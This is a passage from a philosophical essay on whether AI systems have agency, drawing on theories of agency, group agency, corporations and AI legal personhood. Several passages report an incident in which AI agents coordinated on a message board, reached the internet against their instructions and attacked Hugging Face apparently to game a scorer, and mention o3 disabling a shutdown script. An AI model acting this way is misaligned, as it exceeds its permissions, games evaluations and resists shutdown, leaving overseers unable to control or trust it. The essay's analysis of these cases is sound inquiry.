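These two equations don't identify the system as the one that acts. But both depend on background conditions, such as whether there is solid ground under the man's feet, and an agent can sometimes change those conditions. The researchers write this as a third equation, Δp = H(S), where p stands for the conditions the agent can change. The diver uses his muscles to move from solid ground into free fall, whereas the environment doesn't usually change the conditions this way.

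Finally, an agent must act according to its own norms, which means that it can fail to meet them. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it doesn't serve or frustrate any norm that produced it. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the kitten isn't acting because its mother is doing the warming.

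A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It will fall apart unless it keeps taking in food to rebuild itself, so there is something it *ought* to do even if nobody is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought a living thing has an aim because it must keep working to go on existing.

This theory allows an agent's aims to come from outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that many norms come from society, as table manners do, and can still be the individual's own if it adopts them and if succeeding or failing makes some difference to it. They would therefore reject the argument that AI systems have no aims of their own because people supplied them, and their objection is instead that the system has nothing at stake in succeeding or failing.

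A woman on hunger strike seems to refute the researchers' theory, since she deliberately does something that may kill her. They reply that the self an agent maintains can be a network of habits that support one another, as well as a body, so the woman may be starving her body to remain the person she is. This answers the objection but weakens the theory's connection to biology. The researchers accept that life is sufficient for agency when a living thing must regulate its dealings with its environment, but they don't accept that life is necessary, so an AI system could in principle be an agent.

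### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same three conditions to ChatGPT. It concludes that ChatGPT isn't an agent because it fails the conditions of individuality and norms and only partly meets the condition of being a source.

ChatGPT depends on people to produce and maintain it. It is even hard to say whether the candidate agent is the text passing through the model, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Engineers set the model's norms by defining what counts as an error, and making one doesn't endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but never "realizes" them otherwise. It is also a poor candidate for the source of its behaviour because it acts only when prompted and keeps no memory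 of its own. They compare it to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to tell him what he is doing.

In "Transforming Agency", Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Its writing looks purposeful because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose. A chatbot's recipe proceeds sensibly from chopping the onions to serving the soup because it is modeled on recipes by cooks who wanted to make soup.

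Much of what they wrote about the source of behaviour no longer applies to the AI agents of 2026. They had already conceded that a language model comes closer to meeting this condition when engineers add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other agents to work with, and today's agents have all of these. The agents in the breach also changed the conditions under which they worked, by setting up a message board and finding a way onto the internet. By getting onto the internet, an agent changes what its later actions can achieve, much as the diver does by jumping. AI agents also correct many of their mistakes without a person pointing them out.

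Barandiaran and Almendros also reported that AI agents performed far worse than people on tests of agents, and mentioned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, as a new challenge. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up. Humans can solve all the games, but the gap is now far smaller. The smaller gap doesn't affect the main argument, which is about what kind of thing a language model is, not how well it performs.

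Their argument about individuality still holds. The numbers that make up a model don't wear away when nobody is using it, and the agents in the breach did nothing to keep OpenAI's computers running. Some ended their own attempts in order to help the group. Worker bees also die for their colony, but a colony feeds and repairs itself. Considered as one individual, the group of agents maintained only its message board, which lasted as long as they kept posting, and it depended on the company for everything else.

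The argument about norms also largely holds. Failure during training does affect a model, because the training program changes its numbers in response. But failure doesn't threaten the model's existence the way hunger threatens a bacterium's, and after training the numbers usually stay the same whatever the model does.

We can still ask why an aim should require something to be at stake. Suppose two AI agents repair software equally well and in the same way. A company pays for the first agent's computing, while the second must pay for its own out of what it earns and will stop for good when the money runs out. The second has more at stake, but it seems odd to say that only the second is trying to repair the software. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that paying for computing isn't the same as producing oneself. That is true, but producing oneself is even less relevant to the repair.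 They may have explained how something can have interests, which are not the same as aims.

### Agency by degrees

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a lower standard in a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents. They required that an agent and its surroundings affect each other (interactivity), that the agent can change its own state without a direct outside cause (autonomy), and that its experience can alter the rules by which it behaves (adaptability).

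They also thought that the answer depends on what we choose to observe, and gave the example of a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. The British researcher Donald Michie built one in the early 1960s from about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads. Each box stood for a position and each bead for a possible move. After a game, he added beads for moves that had led to a win and removed beads for moves that had led to a loss. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the machine change how it plays, while someone who reads the instructions for moving the beads finds one fixed procedure. AI agents are ambiguous in the same way, because their numerical parameters usually stay fixed while the notes they keep change what they do.

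Floridi later described systems such as ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". Harari credits AI with intelligence, but he means only the ability to attain goals, so much of their disagreement is about what the word means. Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's idea of agency too readily treats a system's outputs as actions. They also quote a 2007 passage in which Floridi predicts that we will "delegate or outsource to artificial agents memories, decisions, routine tasks". Margaryan could agree with that prediction, because people who delegate a task have usually decided what it is for.

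In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin, then a philosopher at Oxford, looked instead at how systems learn. In supervised learning, engineers train a system by correcting its answer to each input, as when they teach a program to label photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and receives rewards, which may come much later. Butlin argued that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't.

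Programs that learn to label photographs and programs that learn by reinforcement both pass a test proposed by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, since both learn to respond selectively to what they receive. Dretske thought that learning could make a reason the system's own. An engineer wires a thermostat so that cold turns on the heating, but a jay that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly avoids monarchs because of its own experience. Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning adds something important, because the system learns to use the effects of its own behaviour. The label a program gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas a program learning to get through a maze can learn to pick up a key that brings no immediate reward, because the key will open a door later.

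Butlin's distinction puts Harari's examples in different groups. Facebook's ranking system relied on a model that predicted clicks, and this seems much closer to labelling photographs than to finding the key. Engineers trained AlphaGo with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, and language models have a similar history. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't make it an agent by Butlin's standard, but training it on long tasks, in which each command changes what it will see next, probably does.

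Butlin (2023) argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by a similar ability, that of modelling what would happen if it acted in different ways. Neither account requires a system to have chosen its aims, so both allow for an agent whose aims all come from its makers.

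In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) describe an agent as a system that things can be "up to". Pushing a glass off the table can be up to a cat, but shedding hair is not. Whether and how a Mars rover explores is not up to the rover, because people prescribe both. An agent's goals and actions depend on what it can do, on its surroundings, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions then change all of these.

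By this standard a bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues use to illustrate agency, is not an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that single-celled organisms respond to things such as light as their species does, not according to individual experience. The two accounts differ on whether need or experience makes an aim one's own, and AI systems have far more experience than need.

In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models weren't yet agents. They suggested combining two existing designs, one that gave simulated characters a memory of their past and another that planned and carried out chemistry experiments. Memory and tools have since become common in AI agents. In the breach, an agent's next step often depended on what it had just learned, and the agents took steps that their instructions had ruled out, so it is hard to say that people prescribed how they would proceed.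 But an agent's experience often ends with its task, so its history as an individual is very short.

We might not need a single threshold for agency. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes describing a system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and to what extent it acts for reasons. A chess program plans well but can do almost nothing outside the game, while a sheepdog affects the world a great deal but doesn't plan a week ahead. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also grades agency, but by how a system maintains itself. It distinguishes regenerating one's own parts, acting to stay viable, adjusting to expected changes, and rebuilding the norms that will define one's future viability. Rebuilding norms comes closest to choosing one's own aims, but the breach provides no good evidence of it.

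Grading describes AI agents accurately, since they resemble people in some respects and thermostats in others. But Harari and Margaryan could agree on every grade and still disagree about whether to call the system an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would not be satisfied with that, because they think having agency differs in kind from having a few qualities that resemble it.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

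Researchers, mainly at DeepMind, tried to turn that difference into an experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water effectively, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if someone fitted a wider pipe.

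Their simplest example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by going where it meant to go or by slipping towards cheese on the left:

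(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. Now suppose somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. The two figures swap, and the mouse should go left if it has had a chance to learn about the change. Or suppose the cheese stays mostly on the right, but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Then it should set off left in order to slide right. A mouse that adjusts in both cases is responding to the consequences of its choice rather than just following a habit of turning right.

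The same method can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the researchers make its chance of finding cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it wanted to be on the right only because the cheese was there, it will stop adjusting to the ice. If it still adjusts, it must want to be on that square for another reason.

A similar experiment could help test the agents' motives in the breach, which METR had to infer from what the agents wrote. Researchers could tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer didn't check how they had obtained their code. If those agents lost interest in Hugging Face, they had wanted to learn about the scorer only as a way to pass.

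Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that designed it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because once training is over, the system's way of responding is fixed and only retraining would adapt it. This gives the instrumental view a precise form, in which much of a simple machine's goal-directedness comes from the people or process that made it.

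Facebook's ranking system, like the thermostat, is probably not an agent by this definition. If users had stopped clicking on outrage, the trained model would have kept predicting those clicks until somebody retrained it on newer behaviour. The system and its regular retraining together could count as an agent.

AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their weights are also fixed after training, but people can tell them that the world has changed, and an agent that learns that one route has closed will often try another. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to explain a change to a person in words. Most of the trained systems they had in mind in 2022 could not respond to such an explanation. We can explain why an AI agent changed its route without mentioning its engineers, whereas we have to mention the engineers to explain why a thermostat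 would have been built differently.

But the definition doesn't determine who owns an aim. A robot mouse with a good enough program for finding cheese would pass the same tests as a live one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method fails when two agents share a goal. In their example, a robot helps a person get what that person wants, and the method wrongly treats the robot's and the person's decisions as those of a single agent. The method therefore can't settle the most common case in this dispute, in which an AI agent pursues something for a user who wants it.

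### Does it depend on how we look?

Kenton and colleagues note that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to agency in general. It adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, splits the one about norms in two (having a goal and adapting to pursue it), and argues that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice the observer makes.

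The observer has to decide where the system ends. When someone feels her way with a stick, the observer can draw the boundary at her hand or at the tip of the stick. The observer also chooses which causes to examine when looking for the source of an action. Goals are a particular problem because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's, that attributing a goal should be useful. The observer must also decide which changes count as adapting. A program that gives different answers to different questions seems to adapt, but it is also following one unchanging rule. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come.

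*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. Barandiaran and colleagues made a related objection in 2009. They argued that if something is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must also be an individual, which would require another observer, and so on forever.

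Neither objection is decisive. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, there is a fact about how fast she is going, whether or not anyone observes it. Agency could also depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact. But Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, because some frames explain much more than others. Describing a rock as trying to convince us, for example, explains almost nothing.

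Frame-dependence helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. If we draw the boundary around a running AI agent, the agent pursues an aim that came from outside and finds its own ways to achieve it. If we include OpenAI's staff and the training process, the aim came from inside the system, and the agent is one part of that system. We need the narrow boundary to explain why the agents chose Hugging Face, and the wide one to explain why such agents existed and ran without proper safeguards. Harari tends to use the narrow boundary and his opponents the wide one, but the two are compatible.

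### Must an agent be alive or feel anything?

Some people would say that no boundary can help, because nothing matters to an AI system. They argue that an aim is a being's own only if achieving it matters to that being, and that nothing matters to a being that can't feel better or worse. On this view, if AI systems feel nothing, they have no aims of their own, however cleverly they behave.

Barandiaran and Almendros appeal to experience too. They point out that reaching for a bicycle feels different from being blown towards it by the wind, and they deny that ChatGPT has the "concern or awareness" that would turn its operations into purposeful acts. But their theory doesn't depend on experience, because they treat a bacterium as a paradigm of agency, and few people think it feels like anything to be a bacterium. We may recognise our own actions by how they feel, even though the feeling isn't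 what makes them actions.

Life and consciousness are therefore separate requirements for agency, and each raises problems. Requiring life, or something organised like life, makes bacteria agents but excludes a conscious machine that never needed to maintain itself. If agency requires consciousness instead, bacteria are not agents, and we can't say whether bees are until we know whether they feel. People also do many things without being aware of them. A woman may drive home while thinking about a quarrel, stop at every red light, and remember nothing of the journey. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can rightly reply that she is still a conscious being who wanted to get home, but the example suggests that awareness was not guiding her driving.

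Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think philosophers hesitate to attribute agency to machines partly because they associate agency with consciousness or biological self-regulation, both of which look very hard to build. Their model deliberately requires neither. This leaves open whether machines can be agents, but anyone who thinks consciousness is essential to agency will reject the model from the start.

Harari also denies that deciding requires feeling, but his claim that AI agents can acquire a will to survive brings him closer to Jonas, for whom aims begin with the need to go on existing. The evidence for such a will is ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down while it still had maths problems to solve. It may have been protecting its existence or only trying to finish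 the problems. One way to find out, following the method of the mouse and the cheese, is to schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. Even if a model resisted then, it might have learned to do so from texts by people who want to live, and its resistance wouldn't show that it felt fear.

If nobody can settle whether agency requires consciousness, Harari can still say that AI systems make decisions in the thinner sense that Butlin and Kenton and colleagues describe, but he needs further argument to say that they want things as the mercenaries wanted land. His opponents likewise can't show that AI is only a tool just by pointing out that it probably feels nothing. The uncertainty matters most for ethics. If an AI system could feel, switching it off or frustrating its aims might harm it, and testing whether it adapts to its surroundings can't show whether it feels.

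Whether AI systems have aims of their own matters much less for safety, because we put safeguards on people too. Banks require a second signature for large payments, even though nobody doubts that the first person to sign is an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest instead that we could trust language models to act unsupervised if they were agents like us, whereas systems with only some agent-like qualities need fail-safes.

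## Corporations and legal persons as a precedent

Economists explain what airlines do by what they are trying to achieve, and historians explain wars partly by what states wanted. Yet few people think an airline suffers when its profits fall. If only things that can feel better or worse can have aims, companies and states have none. An organisation that acts without feeling anything would be a precedent for the kind of agent Harari takes AI to be. He doesn't use this precedent, because he thinks a company's decisions are really those of the people who run it.

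### When a group acts

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011), that some organisations are agents in their own right, over and above their members. List restates their conditions for agency in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by setting out how things should be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. An airline, for example, has booking figures that show how full its flights are, profit targets that its board has adopted, and staff who add or drop routes to meet those targets.

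Most groups aren't collective agents. Pedestrians on the same street, for example, have no common aim. Striking workers do share an aim, but List thinks the individual workers are still the agents. The members of a collective agent don't have to agree, though. A government can pursue one foreign policy for years while its ministers quarrel about it.

List rejects the view that "the airline wants to expand" is just shorthand for what its managers want, using the same argument from explanation that he uses for AI systems. Economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does.

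This argument depends on the social sciences staying roughly as they are. It would fail if economists found a better way to explain firms by looking only at managers. Another argument from List and Pettit starts from a puzzle about voting.

### Three judges and a singer

Suppose a theatre sues a singer for performing elsewhere during the season. She sang two songs at a friend's wedding. Under the law she owes damages only if her contract forbade outside performances *and* the wedding songs were a performance. Three judges vote on each question:

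| | Did the contract forbid outside performances? | Were the songs a performance? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Two of the three judges think the contract forbade outside performances, and two think the defendant gave one. Together, these answers imply that she owes damages, but two judges also think she owes nothing.

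The court can escape the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. The singer then has to pay, although most of the judges think she shouldn't. If the court instead votes only on the damages, she pays nothing, but the majority has no shared reason to give her or the theatre. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. A group can't be sure of reaching consistent answers if it settles each of several linked questions by looking only at its members' views on that question, and treats all members and all questions alike.

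An organisation that has to act on its decisions and keep to them over time can't tolerate contradictions for long, so it needs a procedure that sometimes overrules the majority of its own members. When the court votes on the reasons, nobody can work out its view on damages from the judges' own views on damages. List and Pettit therefore refuse to reduce the group's attitudes to those of its members. They still hold that all the votes and the procedure together determine the verdict, so they don't suppose that a separate group mind exists.

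A sceptic can say that, in that case, only the votes and the procedure exist. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people came to coordinate their intentions. The judges share one intention, to follow the court's procedure, but that alone doesn't tell us what the court will decide. A lawyer preparing the singer's appeal also needs to know the court's reasoning, which may not be the reasoning of any one judge. The voting paradox shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but whether this makes the group an extra agent depends on how much we gain by treating it as one.

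### The East India Company in Bengal

Historians of Bengal gain a good deal from treating a corporation as an agent. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade in Asia, became the effective ruler of Bengal in the decade after its army won the battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. The rains failed in 1769, and Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, estimated that a third of the people died in the famine that followed. Some modern historians think the number was much lower. Hastings reported to London in 1772 that the Company had nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because its collection had been "violently kept up to its former standard".

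Individuals explain some of this history better than the Company does. Robert Clive, who commanded at Plassey, made a fortune from the ruler he put in power. The directors in London often discouraged expensive wars, but their letters took around six months to arrive. Individuals are less useful for explaining the pressure for revenue. Clive left Bengal in 1767, and two other governors had come and gone by the time Hastings took over in 1772, but the demand continued because the Company had troops to pay and shareholders who expected a dividend. If a different man had been governor in 1770, he would probably have collected the tax as well.

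The Company also comes close to meeting Collingwood's test, since its minutes and letters record reasons that a historian can think through again. It had aims, acted on them for generations and changed millions of lives, all without feeling anything. It is a much stronger precedent for Harari's claim than the printing press or the atom bomb.

The corporate precedent is also awkward for Harari, for the same reason that states and markets are. Crediting a company's decisions to its officials lets him keep his claim that AI is the first human creation to make decisions, but he can then no longer use companies as the best example of an agent without feelings.

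### From companies to AI

List thinks that companies and AI systems raise the same problem. Both are non-human, goal-directed entities that can change the social world. His three conditions don't mention a biological body or feelings, so both robots and firms can meet them, and he suggests that we could see group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. A robot that cleans floors may be only an advanced tool, but he thinks that with driverless cars and some medical, financial and military systems, we are dealing with "artefacts as genuine decision-makers, perhaps for the first time in human history".

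That is almost Harari's claim, made three years before *Nexus* and more cautiously. The phrase "first time" fits badly with the suggestion that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence, because people have been setting up companies for centuries. List could reply that a company is not an artefact in the way a car is, since it is made of people.

The main weakness of the precedent is that every act of the East India Company involved a human mind. A clerk understood the letter he was copying, and a tax collector knew what he was taking from a village. The Company felt nothing, but its shareholders wanted their dividends and its collectors feared for their posts. Perhaps it could have aims only because people with feelings supplied them. If so, the Company shows that an agent can lack feelings of its own, but not that an agent can exist when none of its parts have feelings either.

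We can test this objection by imagining an insurance company that gradually replaces its staff with AI systems. In the first year, a system takes over the small claims. Later, other systems set the premiums, invest the reserves and write to customers, and finally the board lets a system decide which kinds of insurance to sell. The company keeps its name, money and contracts, and it still raises premiums after a flood. An economist predicting its prices might not notice any difference. Under List's conditions, we have no reason to say that the company stopped being an agent when the last claims handler left.

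Someone who thinks the aims came from the staff must say that the company lost them at some point, although its behaviour didn't change. That is a possible view, and Searle would probably hold it. The aims could also still be human if a shareholder wants the profits, even if she never asks how the company earns them. But her desire for profits explains why the company exists and very little about which claims it rejects.

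The change would make a practical difference that List's conditions don't capture. Employees carry out a company's policy, but they also leak documents, resign, work slowly and refuse orders. In Bengal, some of the Company's own employees reported abuses to London. A few of the AI agents in the July breach also refused to take part, but if a company gets all its agents from one supplier, they may all refuse the same things or refuse nothing.

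Philosophers have begun to study groups that include both humans and AI systems. The programme of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a University of Oxford workshop held in July 2025, included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group could be blameworthy. A group could also consist only of AI systems, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably didn't form a collective agent in List and Pettit's sense. They divided the work and shared what they learned, but strikers can do that without forming a collective agent, and METR could explain most of the attack by the motives of particular agents.

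In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argued that some groups can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to that of their members. In 2021 he proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality. Neither position follows from the claim that AI systems act. A court can fine a company because the company has money and officers, and an AI system has these only if somebody provides them.

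### Power on paper

Harari thinks AI systems will gain power from inside institutions. According to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, his May 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford took up the objection that AI works only in narrow, artificial settings such as a chessboard and would be helpless in a jungle. He answered that every intelligence depends on an environment that other things have built. Ancient microbes filled the air with oxygen, which made animals possible. In the same way, people have filled the world with records and data, which suits AI.

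The rest of his argument extends his story of the tax lawyer in the savannah. Bureaucracy lets people cooperate in large numbers because it allows them to trust strangers, such as a bank clerk. It consists mostly of words and numbers, in laws, contracts and accounts. AI systems are getting very good at handling these, so they can do the work of bankers and officials without a body. Harari therefore expects AI systems to join our institutions rather than rebel against them, and to decide on more and more loans and legal cases.

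A document doesn't do anything by itself. If a court orders a tenant to leave, somebody has to go to the flat and change the locks. Human judges depend on other people in the same way. A frail judge can send a violent man to prison without touching him because police officers and guards will carry out her order. An AI system in her place would have the same power for as long as they obeyed it.

The argument explains well how something without a body could become powerful, but it doesn't show that the powerful thing is an agent. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, largely because a faulty accounting program called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. People lost their homes and their freedom through documents alone, as Harari describes, yet Horizon was not an agent. Officials gave it this power by trusting its records over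 the word of the accused. To show that AI is an agent, Harari therefore still needs his claim that it makes decisions, which his theory of bureaucracy can't support.

Harari's financial example includes something like an agent. In a July interview with El País, reported by Infobae, he imagined giving an AI system millions of dollars and telling it to make more by buying companies or investing in funds. He thought this was already technically possible and that AI could control the world's financial system within five to ten years if the rules changed. For now, he said, an AI can't have a bank account because it is not a legal entity. This barrier is weaker than it sounds, because a person or company can open the account and let the AI system trade.

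### Taking the power back

People who call AI a tool can reply that institutions would give AI systems their power and could take it away. A bank official's power to lend, unlike a lion's teeth, comes from the bank, which can dismiss him and cancel his password within hours.

The East India Company shows when those who give a corporation power can take it back. Parliament and the Crown, which had renewed the Company's charter, eventually did so. Parliament put the Company under closer supervision in 1773 and 1784, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped its trading altogether in 1833. The Crown took over its government of India in 1858, after a huge rebellion, and the Company was gone by 1874. This took a century, partly because many members of Parliament owned its shares. The right to tax Bengal, however, came from the emperor Shah Alam, who granted it a year after his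 side lost a battle to the Company's army. When Hastings stopped paying the emperor his share of the revenue in the 1770s, Shah Alam could neither make him pay nor take back the grant.

An institution can therefore withdraw power only if it is still stronger than whoever holds that power and notices in time that it needs to. Companies can still switch off the AI systems they use, although OpenAI took more than a week to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had granted those agents access to Hugging Face's systems, so the reply also doesn't account for power that an AI system takes without permission. A bank that puts AI in charge of its lending, audits and security may have nobody left who can tell when to revoke the AI's access.

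The ability to take back AI systems' power has no bearing on whether they act. A minister who signs an order is acting, even if the president can dismiss the minister the next day.

### Gods, ships and slaves

At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he pointed out that New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons and India has recognised gods. He said such recognition had been a legal fiction until now, but that AI systems will soon be able to manage an account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation without human executives or trustees.

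Harari is right that a legal person doesn't have to be an agent, because it can win or lose in court without deciding anything. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two people to speak for it. In 2019 India's Supreme Court awarded a disputed site at Ayodhya to the god Ram, in a suit that a retired judge had filed in Ram's name thirty years earlier. Under US maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship.

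An agent doesn't have to be a legal person either. In 1855 an enslaved woman in Missouri named Celia killed her owner, Robert Newsom, who had been raping her for years. A state law allowed "any woman" to resist rape, but the judge refused to let the jury apply it to her. The court still tried her for murder, and the state hanged her. Missouri law denied her the rights of a person while treating her as someone who could act and be guilty, but her ability to act didn't depend on how the law classified her.

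Philosophers use "person" in yet another sense. Ward suggests that a person in this sense needs agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness, and that even these may not be enough. He mentions that Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a humanoid robot in 2017, which illustrates how little we can learn about a thing from its legal status.

### Where the law stands

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons came from the European Parliament. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that the robots themselves could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 Parliament reversed its position, saying that AI systems have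 no legal personality and don't need one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't create such a status.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024 with similar lists. These legislatures were at least as concerned about natural features such as rivers as about software. Their laws don't imply that AI can't act, since they also deny personhood to animals, which can act. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property, marrying a person or managing a company. Legislators can impose those bans, but their declaration wouldn't determine whether AI systems are sentient.

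Argentina seems to be moving in the other direction. At the end of May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to authorise companies run by non-human entities. In the El País interview, Harari cited this as a government decision, but it was only a bill. In a Financial Times article on 4 June, President Javier Milei promised "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders allowed but not required, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without people behind it, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains.

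The bill is less dramatic than the article. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the bill's definition of an "automated company", which is any ordinary type of company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its normal operation. The definition concerns staff rather than ownership. The company must use its own assets to pay for any damage the AI agents cause, so the company is the legal person and the AI is something it uses. The bill expressly requires human administrators for another new type of company, which runs on rules written into software.

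Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible, told senators on 24 June that automated companies would be liable like other companies, and mentioned Google Maps as an example of AI that people already trust. According to La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, the opposition senator Martín Soria asked what the international body that combats money laundering would think of the reform, and how companies without human workers could help the country develop. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until the government revived it in August. On 19 August, La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that a committee was still hearing experts, who disagreed about the bill. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies but has "human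 responsibility" in its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*.

Harari was wrong about the decision, but his worry still holds. An AI system that runs an automated company could buy, sell and sue in the company's name without being a legal person itself. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since the mid-2010s that US law already allows something similar. In his scheme, someone founds a limited liability company, binds it by contract to follow a program's decisions and then resigns as its only member. Other lawyers reply that state law normally dissolves a company with no members. A ban on AI personhood like Utah's would not obviously stop either arrangement, because the legal person in both is a company. Ohio's bill might stop them, because it would also forbid AI systems to manage companies.
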